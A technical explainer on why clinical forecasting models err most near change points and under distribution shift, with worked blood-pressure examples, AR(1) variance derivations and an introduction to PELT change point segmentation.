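# Forecasting error near change points in clinical prediction models

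## Clinical forecasts, change points and distribution shift

A clinical prediction model is an algorithm that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate something not yet known about them. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, and QRISK3 estimates the risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. Surgical services measure their quality against EuroSCORE, and doctors use QRISK3 to decide who should have preventive treatment (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*).

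Clinical prediction models learn from past patients, so their accuracy depends on new data resembling the old. The data can change suddenly, as when a patient's blood pressure collapses on the operating table, or when a hospital moves to a new record system and some of a model's inputs arrive in a different form. Forecasts tend to be least accurate around such moments. Explaining why requires the terms "change point", from time-series statistics, and "distribution shift", from machine learning.

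### Forecasting a value, predicting an event

Some models forecast the values of vital signs. In *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN*, Nie, Chang and colleagues (2026) built one that uses 24 hours of an intensive-care patient's record to forecast heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and two measures of blood pressure for each of the next six hours. Anyone can check the forecast curves against the monitor as the hours pass.

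Other models predict the risk of an event, commonly sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Sepsis kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, according to *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), which reports on a 2019 public competition to predict it early. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* uses the competition's data and describes the labels. For patients who develop sepsis, every time step from six hours before the recorded onset is labeled positive, and every earlier step is labeled negative. At each step, a model fitted to those labels outputs the probability that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours.

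A good forecast of the vital signs may not be enough to predict the event well. Nie and colleagues derived a risk score from their forecast curves, and it ranked patients less well than a classifier trained directly on the event. The risk score reached 0.603 and the classifier 0.650, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, forecasts how far and for how long a surgical patient's blood pressure will stay below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), then replays several rules for turning that forecast into a warning. How useful the warnings were depended on the rule and the cut-off, so a better forecast does not necessarily lead to better warnings.

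### The parts of a forecast

This example uses Zhao's set-up. A monitor gives one value a minute for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and the model uses the previous 30 minutes to forecast the next 15. Suppose that a patient under anaesthesia has a pressure of about 80 mmHg, and that at 10:00 it falls to 60 and stays there.

The moment at which the model forecasts is the forecast origin. The 30 minutes of past data are its look-back window, and the 15 minutes ahead are its horizon. The distance to the change is the number of time steps (here, minutes) between the forecast origin and the change, counted before or after it. Four origins from the same morning look like this:

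| Forecast origin | Look-back window | Minutes forecast | Distance to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | 9:10–9:39, all near 80 | 9:40–9:54, all near 80 | 20 before |
| 9:50 | 9:20–9:49, all near 80 | 9:50–10:04, ten near 80 and five near 60 | 10 before |
| 10:10 | 9:40–10:09, twenty near 80 and ten near 60 | 10:10–10:24, all near 60 | 10 after |
| 10:30 | 10:00–10:29, all near 60 | 10:30–10:44, all near 60 | 30 after |

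The two middle rows are the difficult cases. At 9:50 the look-back window may contain no sign of the fall, and a model that expects 80 mmHg to continue will be off by 20 mmHg in each of the last five minutes of its forecast. By 10:10 the fall has happened, but two thirds of the window still comes from before it.

Forecasting papers usually use L for the length of the look-back window and H for the horizon, as Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025) do in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*. Models of event risk also have a look-back window and a horizon, and sometimes add a gap between the origin and the period they predict. In the mortality task of *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026), the model predicts death in the 24-hour period that starts six hours after the origin.

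### How to score a forecast

The simplest score for forecasts of values is the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. If a model forecasts 80 and 78 mmHg and the readings are 76 and 80, the errors are 4 and 2 and the mean absolute error is 3 mmHg. This error normally grows with the forecast horizon even when nothing unusual happens, as *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) found for vital signs, so a fair comparison of errors near a change point with errors far from one has to use the same horizon for both.

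Many models also give a range around each forecast. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside that range, and it should be about 95% for a 95% interval. Nie and colleagues' 95% intervals contained 95.8% of the readings and their 50% intervals contained 53.3%, both slightly above target. Those are averages over all forecasts, so coverage could still be poor for the few forecasts made just before a collapse.

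Risk scores need other measures, such as discrimination and calibration. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, if a model gives a group of patients an average risk of 0.4, then 40% of them should have the outcome (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022, *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*).

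AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can keep its AUROC while its probabilities become less accurate. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They trained a model on 2016 and 2017 data to predict, from what a triage nurse records, which emergency patients a hospital near Perth would admit. Over the next six years, its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in training. Its expected calibration error, a summary of the gap between predicted and observed rates, rose from 0.012 to 0.047.

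### Change points and their look-alikes

A series of readings has a change point at time τ if the readings before τ follow one distribution and the readings from τ onwards follow another:

y_t ~ P for t < τ, and y_t ~ Q for t ≥ τ, with P ≠ Q

Here y_t ~ P means that the reading at time t is a draw from the distribution P. A regime lasts from one change point to the next. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, assume that certain statistical characteristics of a signal stay the same within each regime and change abruptly at unknown times. The number of changes may also be unknown. P and Q cannot be observed directly, so a common approach, described in *Detecting Change Intervals with Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2022), is to estimate them from a fixed number of readings on either side of the candidate time.

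In the running example the mean changes, because P centres on 80 mmHg and Q on 60, but a change point can be a change in variability instead. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the surface temperature of a pig's liver, kept outside the body, every ten minutes for a day. At first the temperature varied a lot because the organ resisted changes in its surroundings. After about ten hours the variation dropped, which marked the time when the liver stopped being fit for transplant.

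Several other patterns can be mistaken for a change point. An outlier is a stray value, often a measurement error, after which the series carries on as before. For example, a knocked pressure sensor might give one reading of 60 between readings of 80. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) distinguishes the two by duration, since after a change point the system stays in its new state for longer. Zhao applies a similar rule, starting an episode of low pressure only after two consecutive minutes below 65 mmHg.

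A slow trend is harder to classify, because a literal reading of the definition can make every minute a change point. If blood pressure falls by 1 mmHg every ten minutes, for example, its distribution shifts slightly each minute. The usual solution is to treat the trend as part of the regime, so that a change point is a time when the slope changes. Grantham and colleagues illustrate this with global temperature, where their fitted slope rises from 0.0037°C a year before 1974 to 0.02°C a year after. A daily cycle can also be treated as part of the regime. Blood pressure normally dips at night and rises in the morning, so the morning rise is not a change point, but a night without the dip might be evidence of one.

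How abrupt a change looks also depends on how often measurements are taken. A five-minute fall from 80 to 60 is a single step in Nie and colleagues' hourly data but spans thirty values in Zhao's data, which has one value every ten seconds.

Autocorrelation, the tendency of each reading to resemble the one before it, can make a series wander, staying high or low for some time while the process behind it remains the same. Grantham and colleagues found that an apparent further surge in warming since the 1970s is not statistically significant once the analysis of the temperature record allows for autocorrelation. The surge would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. Patients' vital signs wander too, and methods that report every natural fluctuation as a change produce false alarms. *A Doubly Stochastic Change Point Detection Algorithm for Noisy Biological Signals* warns that these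 false alarms lead staff to distrust the detector, the "cry-wolf" effect.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A change point occurs within a single series, whereas distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train a model and the data that the model now receives. If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, their joint distribution factors into P(X) × P(Y | X), where P(X) is the mix of patients and P(Y | X) is the risk of the outcome for each type of patient. The standard types of shift are named after the factor that changes.

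Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X). At Williams and colleagues' hospital, the mix of complaints that brought people to the emergency department differed strongly from the 2016–2017 mix in every quarter but one over the following six years.

Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y). Wan and colleagues, who use the older name "prior probability shift", give the example of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Its developers used data from patients in secondary care, whom another doctor had already referred. Fewer patients in primary care have a clot, and the model's sensitivity and specificity were both lower there.

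Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same inputs now imply a different risk. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) describes a sepsis-alerting model at the University of Michigan's hospital. When Covid-19 arrived, the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis changed, the model began to raise false alerts, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

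These types of shift overlap more than their formulas imply. In Williams and colleagues' data, the hospital admitted 51.5% of emergency patients aged 65 to 85 and 21.8% of those aged 16 to 45. If those rates stay fixed, an even mix of the two groups gives an overall admission rate of 36.7%, and a mix with 60% older patients gives 39.6%, so a covariate shift alone has produced a label shift. Elayan and colleagues define covariate shift strictly, as a change in P(X) with P(Y | X) fixed, which simplifies the mathematics. Wan and colleagues drop that condition and let several shifts happen together. Their usage seems to fit hospitals better, because new groups of patients often differ in unmeasured ways.

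A fourth type is particular to medicine. A patient's record contains only what someone chose to measure, and those choices are informative because doctors order more tests when they are worried. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, define clinical presence shift as a change in when and what clinicians record, while the patients and their underlying risks stay the same. For example, among intensive-care patients in a Boston hospital who went on to do well, those admitted at weekends had fewer laboratory tests in their first 24 hours than similar patients admitted on weekdays, perhaps because fewer doctors and laboratory staff were at work. A missing test may therefore be weaker evidence on a Sunday than on a Tuesday that nobody saw cause for concern, and a model trained on weekday patients cannot account for this difference.

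### One patient and one hospital

A patient-level change, such as the fall from 80 to 60 mmHg, is a change in one person's physiology or treatment. A hospital-level change is a change in practice, records or case mix that affects many patients. The running example is a hospital that replaces its electronic record system. Finlayson and colleagues note that a new system, or even a routine update to an old one, can unintentionally alter the definitions of variables, so that a model computes its risks from the wrong quantities. Suppose the old system stored every blood pressure that the monitors sent and the new one stores only the values that a nurse confirms. The switch causes a clinical presence shift on a known date. The patients are the same the day after, but the model now has fewer readings for each of them, and the ones it has may be the more worrying ones.

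Real hospital-level changes can be just as sharp. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve years of records from the same Boston hospital. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) follows a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. In the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began to apply the model to a much broader population, and that number jumped to 136, though it stayed near 22 among the original kind of patient.

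A patient-level change can occur without distribution shift. In a third of Zhao's training examples, blood pressure went below 65 mmHg at some point in the next 15 minutes, so the model had plenty of such drops to learn from. The hard part is predicting that a particular patient's pressure will drop in ten minutes. By contrast, when a hospital replaces its record system, it usually knows the date months ahead, but the training data contain no examples from after the change.

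## Why forecasting error rises before and after a change

The fall in blood pressure from 80 to 60 mmHg shows the main reasons why error rises around a change point. Suppose a simple model uses the mean of the last 12 readings, taken one a minute, as its forecast for each of the next six minutes. The pressure drops at 10:00. We first assume that the readings have no noise, so they are exactly 80 before the drop and exactly 60 from then on.

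### Error from the horizon and from the look-back window

The average bias in this table is the amount by which the six forecasts are too high, on average.

| Forecast origin | New readings in the window | Forecast (mmHg) | Forecast minutes after the drop | Average bias (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:54 | 0 of 12 | 80 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 9:55 | 0 of 12 | 80 | 1 of 6 | 3.3 |
| 9:58 | 0 of 12 | 80 | 4 of 6 | 13.3 |
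| 10:00 | 0 of 12 | 80 | 6 of 6 | 20 |
| 10:03 | 3 of 12 | 75 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 10:06 | 6 of 12 | 70 | 6 of 6 | 10 |
| 10:12 | 12 of 12 | 60 | 6 of 6 | 0 |

Before 10:00 the error comes from the horizon, which reaches past the drop. Let d be the position in the horizon of the first minute at the new level, so that d = 6 at 9:55 and d = 1 at 10:00. (This is one more than the distance to the change, because the first minute of the forecast is the origin itself.) Then 7 − d of the six forecasts are 20 mmHg too high, and the average bias is

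20 × (7 − d)/6

From 10:00 the error comes from the old readings still in the window. With k new readings, the bias is

20 × (1 − k/12)

The bias shrinks by only 1.7 mmHg with each new reading, so the forecast takes 12 minutes to catch up with a drop that took one minute.

The average biases at every origin from 9:55 to 10:11 add up to 180 mmHg. For a drop of size D, a window of length L and a horizon of length H, the sum is D × (H + L)/2. A longer horizon adds error before the change, and a longer window adds error after it. The horizon has a similar effect in real data. *L-Drive* (2026) marked the largest jumps in several datasets as changes, then summed the error around each jump above the model's error in calm stretches. This excess grew with the horizon for all three forecasting models compared.

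### Noise and the length of the window

Real readings fluctuate. Suppose that they scatter independently around the current level with a standard deviation of s = 5 mmHg. The expected squared error of a single forecast is then

bias² + s² × (1 + 1/L)

Here s² is the scatter of the future reading, which no forecast can remove, and s²/L is the error from estimating the level with only L readings. With 12 readings the noise terms add up to 27.1, so the typical error, their square root, is 5.2 mmHg. With four readings the sum is 31.3 and the typical error is 5.6 mmHg.

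The shorter window is therefore slightly worse whenever the pressure is stable, but by 10:04 it holds only readings taken after the shift. At 10:03 its typical error is 7.5 mmHg, compared with 15.9 mmHg for the 12-reading window. The better choice depends on how often the pressure changes. With these numbers and one forecast a minute, the four-reading window has the lower average squared error only if 20 mmHg shifts happen more often than about once every four and a quarter hours.

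A window that contains readings from both before and after the drop also distorts the prediction intervals. Suppose the model forecasts a range of two standard deviations either side of the mean, both calculated from the readings in its window. At 10:01, with one new reading, the range is about 63 to 93 mmHg, which excludes the new level of 60. At 10:06 it is about 48 to 92 mmHg, which includes 60 but is more than twice as wide as before the drop. The range narrows again as the old readings leave the window.

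Wang, Stoter and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven moving-window Bayesian inference for transient CO2-temperature network models of buildings*, saw the same thing in a model that forecasts room temperatures from sensor data. When its window overlapped an abrupt change, the uncertainty bands widened and the estimated sensor noise rose. Both quickly returned to normal once the model had data from the new regime. A sudden widening of the bands can therefore be a sign that the window contains a change, although in the blood pressure example it comes too late to help with the first forecasts.

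### Hedging before a change

The forecast described so far ignores the possibility of a drop in blood pressure until one happens. Such drops are common under anaesthesia, so a better model would allow for them, but this makes the forecast less accurate while the pressure is steady.

Suppose that, given everything on the monitor, the pressure at some future minute will be 60 mmHg with probability p and still 80 mmHg with probability 1 − p. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the weighted mean, 80 − 20p. If p is 0.3, the forecast is 74 mmHg, which will be 6 mmHg too low if the pressure holds and 14 mmHg too high if it drops. Ignoring noise, the expected squared error is 84, compared with 120 for a model that always forecasts 80.

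This is hedging, where the model forecasts a value between the possible outcomes because it cannot predict which one will happen. Hedging minimises expected squared error, but it can mislead a reader because a pressure near 74 is unlikely. Minimising expected absolute error instead gives the median, which in the noise-free case stays at 80 until p passes 0.5 and then jumps to 60. A model that outputs a full probability distribution can avoid the problem by giving a 70% chance of about 80 and a 30% chance of about 60.

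Hedging also occurs when a model has learned from very different kinds of series. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against training one general forecasting model on data from every field, partly because a short stretch of numbers often fits several incompatible processes. A steady rise might be random drift, or it might be a machine approaching a set point, where it will level off. With no other information, the model's best strategy is to average the two futures.

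### Averaging over possible change times

After 10:00 the uncertainty is different, because a low reading might come from a new level or from noise at the old one. Downey (2008), in *A novel changepoint detection algorithm*, describes two ways to deal with this. One is to compute a statistic that tends to rise after a change and discard the old data when the statistic crosses a threshold. The other is to mix a forecast that assumes a change with one that assumes none, weighted by the probability of each case. In a note added in 2026, Downey warns that software errors made the paper's numerical results unreliable and recommends Bayesian online changepoint detection (Adams and MacKay, 2007) as an exact way to compute the same probabilities.

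For example, suppose the model has the correct values for the two levels (80 and 60) and the noise (5 mmHg), and a drop has a 1% chance of happening in any minute. The reading at 10:00 is 68, which is about five times as likely at a level of 60 as at 80. Drops are rare, so the probability that one has happened is still only about 5%, and the estimated level, a mix of the two levels, moves from 80 to 79. The reading at 10:01 is 63, which is 270 times as likely at the lower level. The probability of a drop rises to 94% and the estimated level falls to 61.

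In general the new level is unknown too, so the forecast depends on when the change happened as well as on whether it did. The model considers each possible change time k, makes a forecast from only the readings since k, and takes the weighted average:

forecast = sum over k of P(change at k, given the readings) × (forecast if the change was at k)

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. If the assumptions about noise and change times are correct, no other forecast has a smaller expected squared error. The weights shift faster when the two regimes are further apart compared with the noise. After a drop of 5 mmHg with the same noise, the weights would need many more readings to shift, although the forecast errors in the meantime would be smaller.

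### Experiments on the value of the change time

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, measured how much error comes from not knowing when the change happens. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on artificial sequences for which the best possible forecast is known.

In their regression task, each sequence has 30 pairs of an input vector x and a number y. Each y is a weighted sum of the components of x, plus noise. At the change point, a new random set of weights replaces the old one. The transformer reads the pairs so far, with its own parameters fixed, and predicts y for the next x. The change came at a random step between 10 and 20 during training but always at step 12 in the test, so a model could not do well just by treating the middle of that range as the change point.

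The researchers trained versions with four levels of information about the change time and averaged the squared error at each step over 5,000 test sequences.

| Information about the change time | Error before the change | Error at the change | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Higher, because of hedging | Almost ten times the baseline level | Takes several steps to recover |
| The range of possible steps | Higher, because of hedging | Almost ten times the baseline level | Takes several steps to recover |
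| The exact step, but only after the change | Higher, because of hedging | Almost ten times the baseline level | Equals that of the fully informed version one step later |
| The exact step, from the start | Lowest | Roughly the baseline level | Recovers fastest |

Before the change, all four versions had seen the same data, so their errors differed only because three of them had to allow for the possibility that the next pair would come from new weights. This made their predictions worse while the old weights still applied. The version with no information did about as well as the one given the range, but only because every training sequence had its change between steps 10 and 20, so the model could learn the range without being told it.

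The fully informed version also made a large error at the change. It had the exact time of the change, so it did not apply the old weights to the new regime, but it had no pairs from that regime yet and had to rely on typical weights. In the blood pressure example, this would be like a doctor who knows that the pressure will change at 10:00 but not by how much.

The baselines suggest that a better network could remove very little of the remaining error. The fully informed transformer closely matched ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) fitted only to data from the current regime. The transformer given only the range closely matched Bayesian model averaging over the steps in that range. Each baseline is the best possible strategy for its level of information, so the difference in error between the two comes from not having the exact time of the change. The spike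 that remains in the fully informed version comes from having no data from the new regime.

That second source of error depends on how the regimes are related. In another version of the task, the new weights were roughly the old ones with their signs reversed. The best strategy is to estimate the old weights from the old data and flip them, and the fully informed transformer learned to do this. Old data can therefore be useful after a change if something is known about how the change works. For example, a patient's blood pressure before taking a familiar drug is a good guide to their blood pressure afterward.

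Dudley and colleagues repeated the experiment with sequences of 40 states, in which each state is a matrix times the previous state, plus noise, and the matrix changes partway through. These sequences are more like vital signs, because each value depends on the one before. The task is also harder, because soon after the change there may be fewer new observations than the state has dimensions. Error again spiked in every version, and recovery was again fastest in the fully informed one.

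These conditions are favourable because each sequence has exactly one change, the relations are linear, and the test changes fall within the range used in training. The agreement with the baselines therefore shows what a transformer can learn when the training data contain many examples of the right kind of change, but a hospital may not have such data. The paper also forecasts real disease counts around policy changes with known dates, and advance information about the date again reduced the error.

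### Training on average error

Each of Dudley and colleagues' training sequences contained a change. If a training set instead has long stable stretches and few transitions, the usual way of fitting a model gives little weight to errors at transitions. In the window example, if drops of 20 mmHg happen less often than about once every four and a quarter hours, minimising the average squared error will lead to a window of 12 readings rather than four, although the forecast then takes three times as long to recover after a drop.

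Dai and colleagues argue that measures such as mean squared error favour smooth forecasts in general, and that large general-purpose models may in effect become moving averages that need a lot of computation. They present this as an open hypothesis. If it is right, such a model would behave much like the 12-reading mean, and its average score would not reveal the problem.

*Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that lowering the average error can conflict with forecasting hard moments well. Its training method leaves out time steps at which the forecasts are very uncertain, and steps that a small reference model also fits badly. Across eight datasets, the method cut the mean squared error by an average of 37.4% for Informer, an older transformer model, and by 6.5% for iTransformer, a newer one. Many of the omitted steps are presumably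 noise or sensor faults, which are sensible to ignore, but such a filter can hardly distinguish them from an abrupt change that comes without warning. The researchers update the filter during training, partly so that the model can return to rare but important events later, but the average error cannot show whether this is enough.

Squared error also has nearly the opposite weakness, because volatile periods have a large influence on the fit. *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (2026) derives this for a model that estimates a single mean from a mixture of calm and volatile regimes. For example, if 90% of readings have a standard deviation of 5 and the other 10% have a standard deviation of 15, the volatile tenth contributes half of the variance of the estimate. Rare unstable episodes can therefore shift the model's parameters a lot during training. If nothing in the inputs marks the start of such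 an episode, the model learns little from them about when the next one will begin.

Smoothing is sometimes appropriate. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) points out that some forecasting models deliberately treat abrupt movements as anomalies, and that for some uses a forecast of the underlying trend is better than one that follows every jump. A smooth forecast is right when someone knocks a pressure sensor, but for the first minute or two, a knocked sensor and a collapsing patient can produce the same readings.

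### Slower recovery before a change

The explanations so far would apply even if the patient's body behaved normally up to the moment of the change. But in some systems the behaviour changes beforehand, in a way that makes what comes next harder to forecast.

A stable system returns to its usual state after a disturbance. A first-order autoregressive process is a simple model of this:

y(t+1) = a × y(t) + e(t+1)

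Here y is the deviation from the usual level, a is a number between 0 and 1, and e is a new random shock at each step with variance s². Half of any deviation remains after one minute if a is 0.5, and after about 13 and a half minutes if a is 0.95.

The best forecast h steps ahead is a^h × y(t). The shocks that arrive in the meantime make up the error, and each shock has shrunk by a factor of a for every step since it arrived. *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* gives the derivation. The variance of the error is s² × (1 + a² + a⁴ + ... + a^(2(h−1))), which simplifies to

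s² × (1 − a^(2h))/(1 − a²)

The table gives this variance in multiples of s².

| a | 1 step ahead | 6 steps ahead | Very far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 10.3 |

Raising a from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the error variance of a six-step forecast by about 3.5. It doesn't change the error variance of a one-step forecast, so checking only the next reading would miss the problem. At very long horizons the error variance approaches s²/(1 − a²), which is also the variance of the process, as Hitchcock notes in *STAT 520*, a university course on time series. The forecast is then no better than the long-run average.

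These numbers are for a model that uses the current value of a. A model that learned a = 0.5 from stable patients and keeps using it after the true value has risen to 0.95 has a six-step error variance of about 10.0 s². Of that, 4.7 s² comes from the patient's new dynamics and 5.3 s² from the outdated coefficient.

Why would a rise before a change? Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, review the argument for climate systems. Suppose that slow changes in outside conditions are pushing a system towards a threshold at which its stable state disappears. Close to a stable state, one can approximate the system by a pull back towards that state plus random shocks:

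dy = −r × y dt + σ dW

where r is the strength of the pull and dW is a random increment. Readings taken at intervals of length Δ from this system follow the autoregressive process above, with a = e^(−rΔ). As the system nears the threshold, r falls towards zero and a rises towards one. This is critical slowing down. The correlation between each reading and the next equals a in this model, as *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) shows, so one can estimate it directly from a monitor's readings.

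Du Plessis and colleagues list several conditions the argument needs: a slow approach to the threshold, small and simple noise, enough frequent readings, and a consistent trend in the outside conditions. Changes can also happen without these. A large shock can knock a system out of a state that is still stable, and outside conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. A sudden haemorrhage probably resembles these cases more than a slow approach to a threshold, so the system may not slow down beforehand. A system can also lose stability through growing oscillations, which a single coefficient cannot represent.

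A rise in variability alone is weaker evidence, because the variance of y in this model, σ²/(2r), grows if the pull weakens or if the shocks get bigger. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found rising variability before financial crashes but no slowing down, which suggests bigger shocks. *Critical Transitions in Intensive Care Units* looks for both signs in patients with sepsis. Such tests are most useful for detecting a change early.

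### Removable and irreducible error

Separating forecasting error by source would help show how much of the error near a change better modelling could remove. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (Lin, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected squared error into three parts. The first is the variance that remains even for an ideal forecaster with all the relevant information. The second is the information gap, the extra error of a perfect model that has only the inputs the real model gets. The third is the model's own error from imperfect design or fitting.

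The hedging example gives a case with numbers. The pressure may or may not fall by 20 mmHg, and the readings on the monitor imply a 30% chance that it will. Suppose that the drop depends entirely on whether the anaesthetist has just given a certain drug, which the drug record shows and the monitor does not. A model that always forecasts 80 has an expected squared error of 145, made up as follows:

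- 25 is the scatter of the readings, which remains even with the drug record.
- 84 is the information gap. The best forecast from the monitor alone is 74, and it has this much extra error because it has to hedge.
- 36 is the model's own error, the square of the difference between 80 and 74.

A better algorithm would remove only the 36, while giving the model the drug record would remove the 84. If the cause were a blood vessel that burst without warning, no record would contain the information in time, and the 84 would be irreducible. Dai and colleagues state a general version of this limit. If outside interventions drive a series and a model receives only the series' past values, the model's error has a minimum that rises with the size and variability of the interventions. In the example, doubling the drop to 40 mmHg would raise the 84 to 336.

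Lin and colleagues tested 24 forecasting methods on artificial data, for which they could compute the ideal forecast exactly. They changed one feature of the data at a time and measured the effect on each part of the error. When the data switched between regimes more often, 14 of the 24 methods had a higher overall error even though their forecasts were closer to the ideal ones. This is probably because frequent switching makes the future harder to predict but brings the ideal forecast for the distant future close to the overall average, which is easy to learn.

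They then studied systems of four linked series in which the links suddenly became stronger. The error of all six models rose, but the distance from the ideal forecast accounted for only 0.7% to 3.9% of the increase. The rest was new uncertainty that no model could have removed. This result may not carry over directly to patients, because the systems were linear and, by design, stronger links spread random shocks further. In the blood pressure example with the 12-reading mean, by contrast, most of the error after 10:00 comes from old readings that a better model would drop.

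Forecasters can do little to reduce the error before an unforeseeable change unless new information becomes available. The error after the change lasts only until the model adapts, and Dudley and colleagues' results suggest that a good model can adapt within a few steps when the change is large.

Measuring error at known change points also introduces a selection effect. Suppose a model correctly gives a 1% chance in each minute of a drop from 80 to 60 mmHg, and so forecasts 79.8 mmHg. In the one minute in a hundred when the drop happens, the forecast is off by 19.8 mmHg. The forecast looks very poor if only those minutes are examined, although no model with the same information could do better on average over all minutes.

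### Why risk scores can improve as an event approaches

Forecasting error rises near a change, but models that predict the risk of an event often perform better closer to the event. Both patterns can occur in the same patient.

Suppose that the pressure this time falls gradually, by 1 mmHg a minute, from 80 mmHg at 9:45 to 65 at 10:00, and that the event is reaching 65. Other patients stay at 80, and every patient's readings vary around their current level with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. The simplest risk score ranks patients by their latest reading, with lower pressure meaning higher risk. If the noise is normally distributed, the score's AUROC is Φ(g/(5√2)), where g is the gap between the falling and the stable patients' levels and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

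| Time | Falling patient's level (mmHg) | AUROC of the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 9:45 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 9:50 | 75 | 0.76 |
| 9:55 | 70 | 0.92 |

Meanwhile the 12-reading mean gets worse at forecasting the pressure. By 9:57 its window covers the first 12 minutes of the fall, and the mean is 74.5 mmHg. If the fall continues, the pressure will average 65.5 mmHg over the next six minutes, so the forecast will be 9 mmHg too high on average. The risk score is close to its best at this point because the readings show enough deterioration to separate this patient from stable ones, but the mean does not extrapolate the fall.

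Three features of clinical data strengthen the effect. Many events are defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity, as with hypotension below 65 mmHg, so part of the event is already visible in the inputs shortly before it happens. Worried doctors also order extra tests, which reach the model before the event. If critical slowing down occurs in a patient, the rise in *a* that makes the pressure harder to forecast is also a warning sign that a risk model can use.

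The improvement depends on the warning signs. In the example of an abrupt drop at the start of this section, the readings of the patient who has the drop are the same as everyone else's until 10:00, so the AUROC of the same score stays at 0.5 until then.

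## How to measure error by distance from a change

A single average over all forecasts hides large errors near a change. In the blood pressure example, the average biases of the 12-reading forecast at the 17 forecast origins around the drop add up to 180 mmHg. Over a four-hour operation with one forecast a minute, that raises the overall average bias by only 0.75 mmHg, although the forecast made at 10:00 is 20 mmHg too high.

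To see the peak in error, an evaluator has to label the change points, align the forecasts on them and plot error against distance from the change. The evaluator then has to compare the curve with error in stable periods of the same patients, and calculate uncertainty using the number of patients rather than the number of readings.

### Labelling the change points

An evaluator can take the time of a change from a recorded event, such as a drug injection or a hospital's switch to a new record system. These times do not depend on the readings used to score the forecasts. But a drug may take minutes to act, and many drops in blood pressure have no recorded cause.

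A fixed threshold, such as Zhao's rule of two consecutive minutes below 65 mmHg, needs only the readings to mark a change. Doctors act on that level, but the label can come late. If pressure falls by 1 mmHg a minute from 80 at 9:45, it reaches 65 at 10:00, 15 minutes later. A plot aligned on the threshold will then show large errors before the change, even though they occurred after the fall began.

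Other rules define a change by the size of a movement. In *Change Point-Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation*, Tae, Park and colleagues (2026) compared a rule that marks any movement of more than 10 mmHg in systolic pressure, the peak pressure in each heartbeat, with an algorithm that segments the whole recording in hindsight. The rule marked an average of 17.4 points per recording, with a standard deviation of 22.6, and the algorithm marked 9.8, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Both counts include a few extra points added on a fixed two-hour schedule. The rule's wide spread suggests that it marks points very often in patients whose pressure is naturally variable.

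### How PELT segments a series

The algorithm was PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. It chooses the number and positions of the change points that minimise

total cost = sum of the segments' costs + β × (number of change points)

The cost of a segment measures how badly a single regime fits its readings. A simple choice is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean. Adding change points improves the fit, so the penalty β sets how much each one must reduce the total cost to be included.

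Suppose there are 20 noise-free readings, taken once a minute from 9:50. Splitting them at a drop of size D lowers the sum of squared errors around the segment means by D² × mn/(m + n), where m is the number of readings before the drop and n is the number after.

| Readings | Cost as one segment | Change points needed to fit exactly | PELT marks them if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 80, ten at 60 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
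| Nineteen at 80, one stray 60 in the middle | 380 | 2 | 190 |
| Ten at 80, ten at 75 | 125 | 1 | 125 |

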